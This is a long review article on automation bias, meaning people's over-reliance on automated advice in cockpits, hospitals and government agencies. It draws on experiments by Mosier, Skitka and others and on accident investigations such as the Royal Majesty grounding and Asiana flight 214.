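# Automation bias in aviation, medicine and public administration: the evidence on over-reliance on automated advice

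## What automation bias is and how studies detect it

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996, in research on airliner cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of pilots, they and their colleagues wrote of people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and researchers in medicine and public administration still quote that wording. Some other definitions are looser, such as the one in *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). They called it the tendency to over-rely on automation, without specifying how much reliance is too much.

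A decision aid is any system that alerts a person or recommends a judgment or action but leaves the decision to that person. Cockpit warning displays, prescribing software and fraud-risk scores in a benefits office all qualify. Organisations often keep a person in charge because they assume that person will catch the aid's mistakes. Catching them requires verification, which means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting on it. In automation bias, people rely on the aid instead of verifying its output.

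### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five of the team's studies, distinguished two errors. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker recognises both words and underlined neither. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to clinicians who take advice from current AI systems.

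Automated aids can alert users to a condition or recommend a judgment or action. Alerts leave the response open and invite omission errors, because users come to assume that all is well when there is no alert. Recommendations invite commission errors, because they give users an answer to carry out. In practice the two functions overlap. An alert that a drug is dangerous for a patient is in effect advice to withhold it, so a false alert can also lead to a commission error. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) deal with this overlap by focusing on what the user does. Acting on a warning is compliance, and taking no action because there is no warning is reliance. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors.

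Skitka's definition of a commission error covers two failures. A driver may never look at the road sign that contradicts the navigation, or may see it and follow the navigation anyway. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after consulting all the information they needed to reject it. Telling these people to check would probably do little, since they had already checked.

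Automation complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, so that the person can miss its failures. A night guard who is told to read the alarm panel every hour but reads it once a shift, because it has never been wrong, is complacent even if nothing happens that night. Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it, and they report Neville Moray's objection that the word blames the operator when the problem often lies in the tool. The integrated attentional model, a later theory, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention.

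### Three early explanations

Skitka and her colleagues first explained automation bias with three ideas from social psychology. The first is that people avoid mental effort. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), and an aid spares them the work of scanning and comparing instruments. The second is that people tend to defer to authorities, and many regard a computer as better informed than they are. The third is shared responsibility. People exert themselves less in groups than alone (they even clap and cheer less loudly), and a person may treat the computer as another crew member who is also keeping watch.

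Skitka's own data fit some of these explanations better than others. In one of the NASA studies, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. Yet on average they estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. The experimenters had also told them that the gauges were always accurate. Belief in the aid's superior ability, at least as measured by a questionnaire, therefore cannot explain much of the result.

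The effort account also has a gap. Students with the aid rated the task as no easier than the others did, reported trying just as hard, and did no better at the simultaneous steering task, where any attention the aid saved might have shown up. But self-reports of effort are weak evidence, and Alberdi and colleagues describe a version of the account, taken from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, that relies less on laziness. In this version, operators with a heavy workload know the aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it to keep capacity for other tasks.

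Shared responsibility can explain automation bias even when people do not trust the tool, because a person can leave the monitoring to it merely because it is there. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) applies this idea to government, where an official may feel less accountable for a decision that software appears to have made. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues judged that the literature had still not established which of the proposed causes were real, or under which circumstances.

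### What researchers compare aided decisions with

To say that an aid misled people, a researcher needs something to compare their aided decisions with. Aviation, medicine and public administration have chosen different comparisons, and a hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters.

A benefits officer must decide whether to refer a claim for fraud investigation. The software recommends referral because the claimant's income fell suddenly. Payslips and a dismissal letter in the file explain the fall, so referral would be a mistake. Four groups, each of 100 officers, judge this file.

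| What the officers see | Officers who wrongly refer the claim |
|---|---|
| The file, with no advice | 20 |
| The file together with the software's advice | 50 |
| The file first, then the software's advice | 20 before the advice, 35 after it |
| The file together with the same advice, from a human expert | 50 |

Comparing aided with unaided officers, the usual design in aviation research, shows whether the aid changes how many mistakes people make. Here it adds 30 mistakes. Comparing each officer's answers before and after the advice, as many clinical researchers do, shows whether advice can overturn a judgment that someone has already formed. Here it overturns 15 judgments. Comparing responses to software advice with responses to identical human advice shows whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. Here they do not. All three results concern the same file and the same mistaken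 advice, so a team could report a great deal of automation bias or none, depending on whether it ran only the first comparison or only the last.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose study is the leading one in public administration, chose the human comparator. Their hypothesis was that decision-makers would follow algorithmic advice more readily than human advice when the same outside evidence contradicted both. That suits an agency that is replacing expert reports with software and wants to know what will change. It cannot reveal a tendency to defer to advice of every kind, which would still send innocent claimants to the fraud team. (The authors also tested selective adherence, the readier following of advice that matches one's stereotypes, with results that differed between citizens and civil servants.)

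The before-and-after design probably understates the problem in a different way. Officers who must write down an answer before seeing the advice have to read the payslips first, so the advice can change their answer but can't replace their search. Alberdi and colleagues discuss this same procedure as a safeguard that system designers might adopt, so an experiment that includes it is a poor guide to workplaces that don't. Some people would also change their answers on a second look without any advice, and measuring how many requires a further control group.

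Commission errors are difficult to measure by comparing people with and without an aid. In Skitka's study, both groups faced the same six events that the aid failed to announce, so she could compare their omissions directly. She had no such baseline for wrong instructions, because the students without an aid received none. Lyell and colleagues obtained a baseline in their prescribing experiment by counting how often medical students withheld a safe drug when no alert had appeared.

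Some studies fall outside all of these designs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Accuracy fell steeply when the suggestions were wrong. That difference reflects both how much the right suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt, and separating the two effects would require unaided readings of the same images.

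### Why an error after wrong advice may not be bias

People also make mistakes without automated advice, so studies need to compare error rates with and without it to measure automation bias. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students missed a dangerous prescription in 77.8% of scenarios when the software failed to flag it, and in 49.1% when no software checked their work. The missing alert therefore accounts for about 29 percentage points, and most of the misses would have happened anyway. Students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios after a false alert, compared with 7.4% when they worked without alerts, so nearly all of those errors trace back to the software.

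A person may be right to follow an aid even when doing so leads to an error. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, and their example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the specialists who read them. Suppose the software rarely misses a cancer. Readers correctly learn that an unmarked area seldom contains one, and spend their limited time on the marked areas. They may also require stronger evidence before recalling a woman for an unmarked borderline feature, because the marks lead them to recall more women and a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. In both cases readers will miss some cancers they would have caught without the software, while possibly missing fewer in total. It is hard to call this bias, since the word implies that the readers should have acted differently.

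Experimenters can rule out part of this defence by stating which source is authoritative. Skitka told her students that the gauges were 100% accurate and the aid was not. Lyell and colleagues told theirs to follow the drug reference wherever it and the alerts disagreed. A participant who has seen the contradiction and still follows the aid then cannot justify that choice on grounds of accuracy. The instruction helps less in judging omission errors, because looking at a gauge takes attention from something else. A researcher must say how much checking would have been enough before calling a participant's checking inadequate.

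Aids can also cause errors in people who do not defer to them. Ruling out false marks on a scan one by one uses up time needed for a full search. A reader may also dismiss a correct mark because it appears among obviously false ones. Alberdi and colleagues report evidence from breast screening that readers could do worse with the software even on cases where its output was correct. A comparison with unaided readers correctly counts all such errors as harm from the aid, but they are not automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense.

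### The overall effect of an aid

An aid can lead people into new errors and still leave them better off. Goddard and colleagues observed that most research on clinical decision support found improved performance overall, alongside new errors that often went unrecognised. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the aid is right:

**error rate with aid = r × (error rate when advice is right) + (1 − r) × (error rate when advice is wrong)**

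Here r is the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct, including cases in which it correctly gives no alert. The aid is wrong in the remaining share, 1 − r. The error rate when advice is right is seldom zero, because people sometimes reject or ignore good advice (under-reliance). Lyell and colleagues' students, for example, overrode correct alerts and made the prescribing error anyway in 8.3% of scenarios. The error rate when advice is wrong includes the effect of any automation bias and the mistakes people would have made unaided. The result is an average of the two error rates, weighted by how often each situation arises. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, took the same general approach when they treated the user and the tool as a single system and set out to estimate how often it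 fails.

Write R for the error rate when advice is right, W for the rate when it is wrong, and U for the rate of unaided people on the same mix of cases. The aid reduces errors if r × R + (1 − r) × W is less than U. Provided that W is larger than R, this rearranges to

**r > (W − U) / (W − R)**

which is the reliability that the aid must exceed to be worth having. The bar rises as wrong advice does more damage (a larger W). It also rises as right advice helps less: if people with right advice do no better than unaided people, R equals U and the required reliability is 100%, which no aid can exceed.

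The quantities are not independent. Users who learn that an aid is seldom wrong have reason to check it less, so an improvement in r can push W up. Combining W from an experiment with the reliability of a commercial product is therefore risky. Lyell and colleagues' software was faulty in half of the scenarios in which students had it, and doctors who met a fault once a month might well respond differently. The formula also gives every error the same weight. As Alberdi and colleagues point out, an aid that lowers the risk for the average patient may raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, and an overall error rate would not show this.

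## Accident investigations, incident reports and public inquiries

Pilots and investigators were describing over-reliance on automation about twenty years before Mosier and Skitka named automation bias. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began collecting confidential reports of mishaps and near misses in 1976, and its analysts used "complacency" as one of the codes for sorting them. The code meant a lapse in vigilance by someone who assumed, without good grounds, that the system was working properly. In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener published a survey of 100 airline captains, more than half of whom called complacency a leading factor in accidents. Funk and colleagues (1999) also counted it among the contributing factors in their analysis of accidents.

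This early material records what the profession believed. A captain's view of why other crews crashed is an opinion, and an analyst who codes a short narrative as complacency has to guess at the writer's state of mind. Full investigations are more informative because they describe what people could see and how they responded.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates both air and marine accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

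The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before. Within an hour the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from compass heading and speed, with no correction for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and added two small codes to its screen, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for the lack of a satellite solution. The installer had never connected the louder external alarm.

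The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The receiver flagged them as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot's alarm for bad position data compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both calculations now used the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. For 34 hours the map on the central console showed the ship on its intended track while wind and sea pushed it west.

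In the last four hours the officers had several chances to notice.

| Time on 10 June | Information other than the map | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A radar target appeared where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes; glare hid it from view | Assumed it was that buoy (it was probably one marking a wreck well to the west) |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on Nantucket | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
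| By about 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | Told the captain he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledged the report and did nothing more |

The ship struck at 22:25. When asked why he had reported a buoy he never saw, the second officer said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy.

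The bridge also had Loran-C, a separate navigation system using radio stations on land, which showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The second officer testified that he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that no one had deliberately cross-checked them. The captain did require his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the map and provided no independent check. A depth alarm could have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, its harbour setting.

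The officers made both of the errors Skitka describes. They assumed the GPS was sound because the position alarm hadn't gone off (omission), and the second officer followed the map even though his lookouts' reports contradicted it (commission). In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed "overreliance on the automated features" first, followed by the company's failure to train its officers, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues. Its analysis cited Mosier and Skitka's research to support the point that automation can bias decisions. The case illustrates their theory well, but the investigators already knew the theory, so their findings aren't independent evidence for it.

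Critics have objected to the board's explanation for opposite reasons. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade publication Professional Mariner, complained that the board had concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. That seems unfair, because in the same statement of cause the board also blamed the second officer for ignoring cues.

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, thought the board had been too hard on the crew. They distinguished data that, in hindsight, were available from data that people could observe at the time. The two codes were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a screen a few inches across, at a chart table behind a curtain. The chirp came at a busy moment, around the time the harbour pilot was leaving. Officers who walked back to the chart table were looking for a position and found one. In Lützhöft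 and Dekker's view, they were attending to the display exactly as their job required.

This argument is persuasive about the codes, but much less so about the last two hours. The lookouts reported the red lights and the white water directly to the second officer, and he didn't need to know how the receiver worked to take their reports seriously.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aeroplane was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster, but the mode started a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle (the system that adjusts engine power) into HOLD,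 a mode in which it does not control airspeed.

All three pilots in the cockpit believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. None of them noticed the word HOLD, shown in green on a display in front of each of the two pilots at the controls. At 500 feet the speed was correct and the aeroplane was only slightly high, but the engines were at idle and the descent rate was about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach at that point. As the aeroplane sank, lights beside the runway turned red to show that it was too low, and the airspeed indicators showed the speed falling. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014), Roger Cox, who had worked on the investigation for the NTSB, put the time between the speed dropping below its target and someone advancing the throttles at 28 seconds, which he thought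 was ample.

He also stressed that the automation had worked as designed. The 777 has a feature that normally activates the autothrottle when speed drops too low, but not in HOLD mode. Many of the 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know this. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides omitted it, and the simulator exercise demonstrated only the feature working. One instructor had encountered the exception and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying that day, but the airline never added it to its manuals.

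The crew checked their speed too little, which fits complacent over-reliance on automation, but they also misunderstood what the automation was doing. A pilot who knows that he must control the speed himself in HOLD mode has a strong reason to watch it. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traced the loss of automatic speed control to this misunderstanding. It also criticised an airline policy that encouraged full use of automation and discouraged manual flying, so the pilots' reliance was partly obedience to their employer.

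The board listed "automation reliance" as one of four reasons for the poor monitoring, along with expectancy, workload and fatigue. Its formal statement of probable cause cites inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the unintended switching-off of automatic speed control, but not automation reliance. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* reported that the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said publicly that the crew had over-relied on automated systems. Anyone counting accidents "caused by over-reliance" would have to decide which of these statements to use.

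### An antibiotic overdose in a children's hospital

Medicine has no equivalent of the NTSB's long public record, and hospitals seldom publish their investigations in full. One exception is a 2013 overdose at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, where a 16-year-old boy received 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic instead of one. In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the physician Robert Wachter reconstructed the case from interviews.

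The doctor meant to order 160 milligrams. The prescribing software was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied her 160 by the boy's 38.6 kilograms and produced an order for more than 6,000 milligrams. It then warned her of an overdose. She dismissed the warning, and the pharmacist who reviewed the order dismissed the one he received. Both were used to frequent alerts that rarely mattered. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse found the number strange, but when she scanned the barcode, the system confirmed that the dose matched the order, and she gave it. The boy had a seizure but survived.

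The doctor and the pharmacist ignored the software when it was right, which is under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. Only the nurse relied on the machine too much. Her scanner checked whether the tablets matched the order, and she took a match as evidence that the order itself was safe. Calling the pharmacy or the doctor would have been a partly independent check, although the pharmacist had already approved the dose. Telling all staff to trust alerts less would have made the doctor's and the pharmacist's errors more likely.

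### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits, often demanding that they repay sums they could not afford. A parliamentary committee of inquiry reported in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. The scandal involved an algorithm, but the evidence that officials deferred to it is weaker than writers on automated government often suggest when they cite the case.

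From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The selection of cases was therefore discriminatory whether or not officials trusted the score, because even a reviewer who distrusted every flag would have examined a disproportionate number of foreign nationals.

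Amnesty found that reviewers were not told why the model had scored an application as high-risk. They could examine the parents' paperwork but could not test the reason for suspicion. Automation bias could easily have arisen in these conditions. To show that it did, an investigator would need files where the documents cleared the family and the official followed the model's flag anyway.

Much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had causes other than the risk model. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall or a missing document, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. An official who applied this rule to a real but trivial mistake could reach a ruinous result without an algorithm. Many families also came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency,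 not because of the risk model. Shortly after the scandal, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested experimentally whether Dutch civil servants defer to algorithmic scores.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was the subject of a royal commission, contrasts with cases of automation bias. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they correctly claimed benefits for being out of work. At the scheme's height, the system raised debts on this basis with no official weighing the evidence first, so people were harmed by a bad calculation rather than by an official's over-reliance on automated advice.

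### What an investigation can establish

These cases show that trained people with a lot at stake sometimes accept an automated output when better information is available. They also show how this happens, in detail that experiments rarely match. The Royal Majesty's officers had relied on a GPS that had performed well for three and a half years, and no laboratory experiment gives participants that much experience with a system before it fails.

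Accident investigations provide very little evidence about frequency. Investigators study voyages that end in a grounding, not those on which a ship reaches Boston on time with its Loran-C receiver unchecked. If most watch officers of the period neglected this second receiver, then finding the same habit on the one ship that grounded shows what was normal but is only weak evidence that the habit was dangerous. Estimating the risk would also require records of uneventful voyages.

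These investigations also do not show whether people without the aid would have done better. The NTSB argued that an alarm comparing the two receivers might have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding, but that argument is about improving the automation and leaves open how the ship would have fared without any. Older methods of navigation had also failed in the same waters. Professional Mariner noted that the Royal Majesty passed close to where the Argo Merchant had grounded and broken up 19 years earlier, before its officers had GPS to rely on.

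### Is complacency a "folk model"?

A more basic objection is that "complacency" may not explain anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific account. The first of their three criticisms is that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific, measurable parts. Saying that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent doesn't explain where they were looking or what they expected to see.

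Dekker and Hollnagel's second criticism is that folk models cannot be proved wrong. The reasoning in an accident report easily becomes circular when a crew is said to have missed a warning because they were complacent, and the evidence of their complacency is that they missed it. The third criticism is overgeneralisation, or applying a word to situations it was never meant to cover. Attributing the Asiana crew's ignorance of HOLD to complacency could be an example, since a person can misunderstand a machine without being complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

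Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three related concepts (situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation). They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings. Their most important argument was that the concepts are distinct from performance. An experimenter can measure trust before the automation fails and use it to predict who will miss the failure. The prediction can turn out false, so the explanation is not circular.

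That is a good defence of laboratory research, but it helps accident investigators much less, because nobody measured the second officer's trust in the GPS before the Royal Majesty sailed. The three concepts that Parasuraman and colleagues set out to defend also did not include complacency, the central example in the original criticism.

The disagreement also concerns blame. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that their field has always treated people as unreliable components to be trained, constrained or replaced, even though the variability of human performance makes up for the gaps in every design. Moray objected to the word "complacency" on similar grounds, and the Royal Majesty case lends his objection some support. The manufacturer warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the autopilot, and the shipping company had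 not bought the manufacturer's training.

But the objection applies more to the word "complacency" than to the conduct. The second officer testified that checking the GPS against Loran-C was not his practice. That was his habit before anything went wrong, and it would have been his habit even if the ship had arrived safely. An investigator can report it, and compare it with the rule that navigators should use two independent sources, without theorizing about the officer's state of mind. Experimenters who study complacency have increasingly done the same.

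## Flight-simulator experiments with faulty automation

In a flight simulator, researchers can give every crew the same fault at the same point in the flight and record what each one does. They can also give some crews different equipment to estimate how often people would have made the mistake anyway. Accident investigators can't do either of these things. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues ran many of the best-known experiments of this kind in the 1990s, when airlines were replacing dials and printed manuals with computer displays.

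### Shutting down the wrong engine

When an engine malfunctions, pilots work through a checklist. With a paper checklist, they read each item and check the instruments themselves. An auto-sensing electronic checklist takes readings from the aircraft's systems and shows the crew which steps remain. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) reported in *Electronic Checklists* on a simulation in which crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine. The checklist pointed to an engine that seemed to be on fire, but the instruments showed that this engine was recovering and that the other was more badly damaged. The wrong engine was shut down by 75% of crews with the auto-sensing checklist and 25% of those with the paper one. Crews with the electronic version also discussed fewer pieces of information before deciding, which comes close to directly showing that an aid can replace people's own search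 for information.

Both percentages are multiples of 25%, so each group may have had only four crews. If so, the gap between the percentages would amount to two crews, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

Boorman (2001) listed the mistakes that crews make with paper checklists, such as forgetting a step postponed until later in the flight, or carrying out the wrong steps when several related failures call for conflicting actions. An electronic checklist can attach the postponed step to the approach checklist and gather the correct steps into a single list. An experiment built around one misleading checklist cannot measure these benefits, so the result doesn't mean that paper is safer in general.

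Boeing and Airbus cockpits now have electronic checklists. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, by Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, proposes automating the handling of the checklist itself, because crews under time pressure still make errors with the existing displays. A crew using such a system might have even less reason to go through the instruments item by item, so the 1992 experiment would be worth repeating with more crews.

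### The false fire warning

In a 1998 experiment described in Aviation Today, Mosier and colleagues studied professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that, besides the message on the central warning display, five other indicators would help confirm an engine fire. During the flight the display showed a fire message, but the confirming indicators did not appear.

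Every pilot shut down the engine, though Aviation Today reported "virtually all". Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots' answers make the shutdown harder to defend as normative reliance, the reasonable dependence on an aid that Alberdi and colleagues describe. When asked, the pilots rejected the policy that might justify it, which is to accept unnecessary shutdowns so that no real fire is ignored. But they answered without time pressure, and a pilot who believes an engine is burning may have good reason to act before checking five more indicators.

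The pilots also made omission errors in about 55% of the cases in which the automation failed without alerting them. Both this figure and the unanimous response to the fire message come from a small sample, and the result for commission errors rests on a single false warning in one scenario. They are therefore weaker evidence than they look that professionals are as prone to automation bias as anyone else, although they have often been cited for that claim.

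More importantly, the experiment had no comparison group of pilots flying without the automation. A pilot in an older cockpit would also have had a fire bell and a red light, and might have shut down the engine just as promptly. Some of the faults that pilots missed may have been hard to spot with any equipment. The experiment shows that experienced pilots make these errors when they have automated aids, but not how many of the errors the aids caused.

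### Remembering signs that were not there

When justifying their decision to shut down the engine, 67% of the pilots recalled at least one sign of fire that had not been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, called this phantom memory and reported that it appeared again in a study of crews that she and her colleagues published in 2001.

Mosier's explanation is that experience can mislead pilots in an automated cockpit. The instruments are so reliable that their readings almost always agree, and pilots learn to read them all together at a glance. When one indicator signals a fire, a pilot expects the other usual signs and may "see" them even if they are absent. She argues that checking a modern cockpit requires slower, more deliberate reasoning, because a display can look right but mean something else.

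Her example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed that the crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the control panel showed "–33", which in the selected mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aeroplane hit a mountain several miles short of the airport.

Phantom memory fits this account, but the experimenters asked for explanations after the flight, which leaves another possibility. A pilot may have seen only the warning message, shut down the engine, and filled in the other signs later when asked to explain the decision. The false memory would then show how people justify a decision but not why they made it. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence from the moment of the decision, such as a record of what the pilot looked at or said aloud.

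Either way, accident investigators have reason to be cautious, because a pilot who honestly reports having checked several indicators may not have seen what he remembers. The Asiana and Royal Majesty investigators could check the crews' recollections against recorded data, but many incident reports consist of little more than the pilot's account.

### Accountability

The 1998 experiment also tested whether pilots would check the automation more carefully if they expected to answer for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

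Mosier later cited the second result as a sign that accountability encourages careful checking. The summary in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, mentions only the same kind of association. But the association is a poor guide to what an airline should do, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, whatever their employer demands. Pilots who had just checked carefully may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable. Imposing accountability, the part of the experiment that could have established cause and effect, made no significant difference. Skitka and others later tested more specific forms of accountability.

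### Students who knew the gauges were right

Skitka's experiment with 80 students, published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, included an unaided group, which the pilot study lacked. According to her NASA report, each student completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

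The eight flights included 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no advice on six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events caught, out of 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
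| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka writes in her discussion that students with the automated aid caught 65% of unannounced events, but her results show that they caught 59%, missing an average of 2.44 out of six. Aviation Today's figure of 41% missed matches those results. The 65% may be a mistake, since it is also the share of wrong instructions that students followed.

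Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. This lenient scoring probably explains why unaided students seemed to do better on these six events (97%) than on the 88 ordinary ones (82%). She scored both groups the same way, so the comparison between 59% and 97% is still fair, but it measures whether students noticed the events, not whether they handled them correctly.

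The aided students knew from their instructions that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid sometimes was not. Without that information, a student who suspected that the gauges were less reliable than the aid, which gave correct instructions about 94% of the time, could sensibly have followed the aid. All the aided students still remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

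Even so, the students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. All but one followed at least one of the six, and 23% followed all of them, so the errors weren't confined to a few careless participants. Button presses alone can't show whether the students saw the gauges and disregarded them or never looked.

Skitka also compared the students' errors with their answers to a questionnaire. Those who estimated that the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka concluded the opposite in her text, apparently because she read a high estimate of the aid's mistakes as a sign of confidence in it. The students filled in the questionnaire after the task, and those who had caught more of the aid's mistakes would naturally have reported more of them, so the correlation doesn't show that distrust protected them.

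Despite its faults, the aid improved the students' overall score by about five events in 100 (last row of the table). With the aid, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer of the other 12. This score counted all events equally, whereas in an aircraft one missed engine failure could matter more than many late radio calls.

### Advice that narrows the search for a plan

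Many tasks have no gauge that shows the right answer. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 airline pilots who had to choose new routes during a flight, for example to avoid storms. The researchers gave them versions of a planning tool that automated different amounts of the task. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out consequences such as fuel use. In a more automated version, the computer also proposed a route.

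Some of the proposed routes were poor because the program's model of the situation left out things a pilot would consider. Pilots who saw a poor proposal were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to develop their own using a less automated tool.

The researchers also asked the pilots to think aloud as they worked, which gave evidence of their reasoning. A computer's proposal could influence how a pilot explored the problem, including which alternatives he considered. This differs from the students' failure to act on a gauge. A pilot may examine the proposed route carefully, find nothing obviously wrong, and still miss a better one because he never looked for it. Telling pilots to verify the computer's answer would not necessarily help, since they could confirm that the route was feasible without realizing it was a bad choice.

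### Icing and the cost of wrong instructions

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, in which the surface no longer produces enough lift. Wing and tail stalls are easy to confuse, and they require roughly opposite recoveries, so the wrong response can make the stall worse. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a research programme to develop a "smart icing system" that would detect ice, estimate its effect on the aircraft's performance and control, and report this to the crew.

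Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two ways of presenting the output of an automated aid for in-flight icing. A status display showed pilots the icing condition, and a command display showed them what to do about it. The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, which had the status display, the command display or neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

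In simulated icing conditions, pilots stalled on 30.00% of approaches without an aid, 18.08% with accurate information from an aid, and 88.89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information was most harmful when it came from a command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

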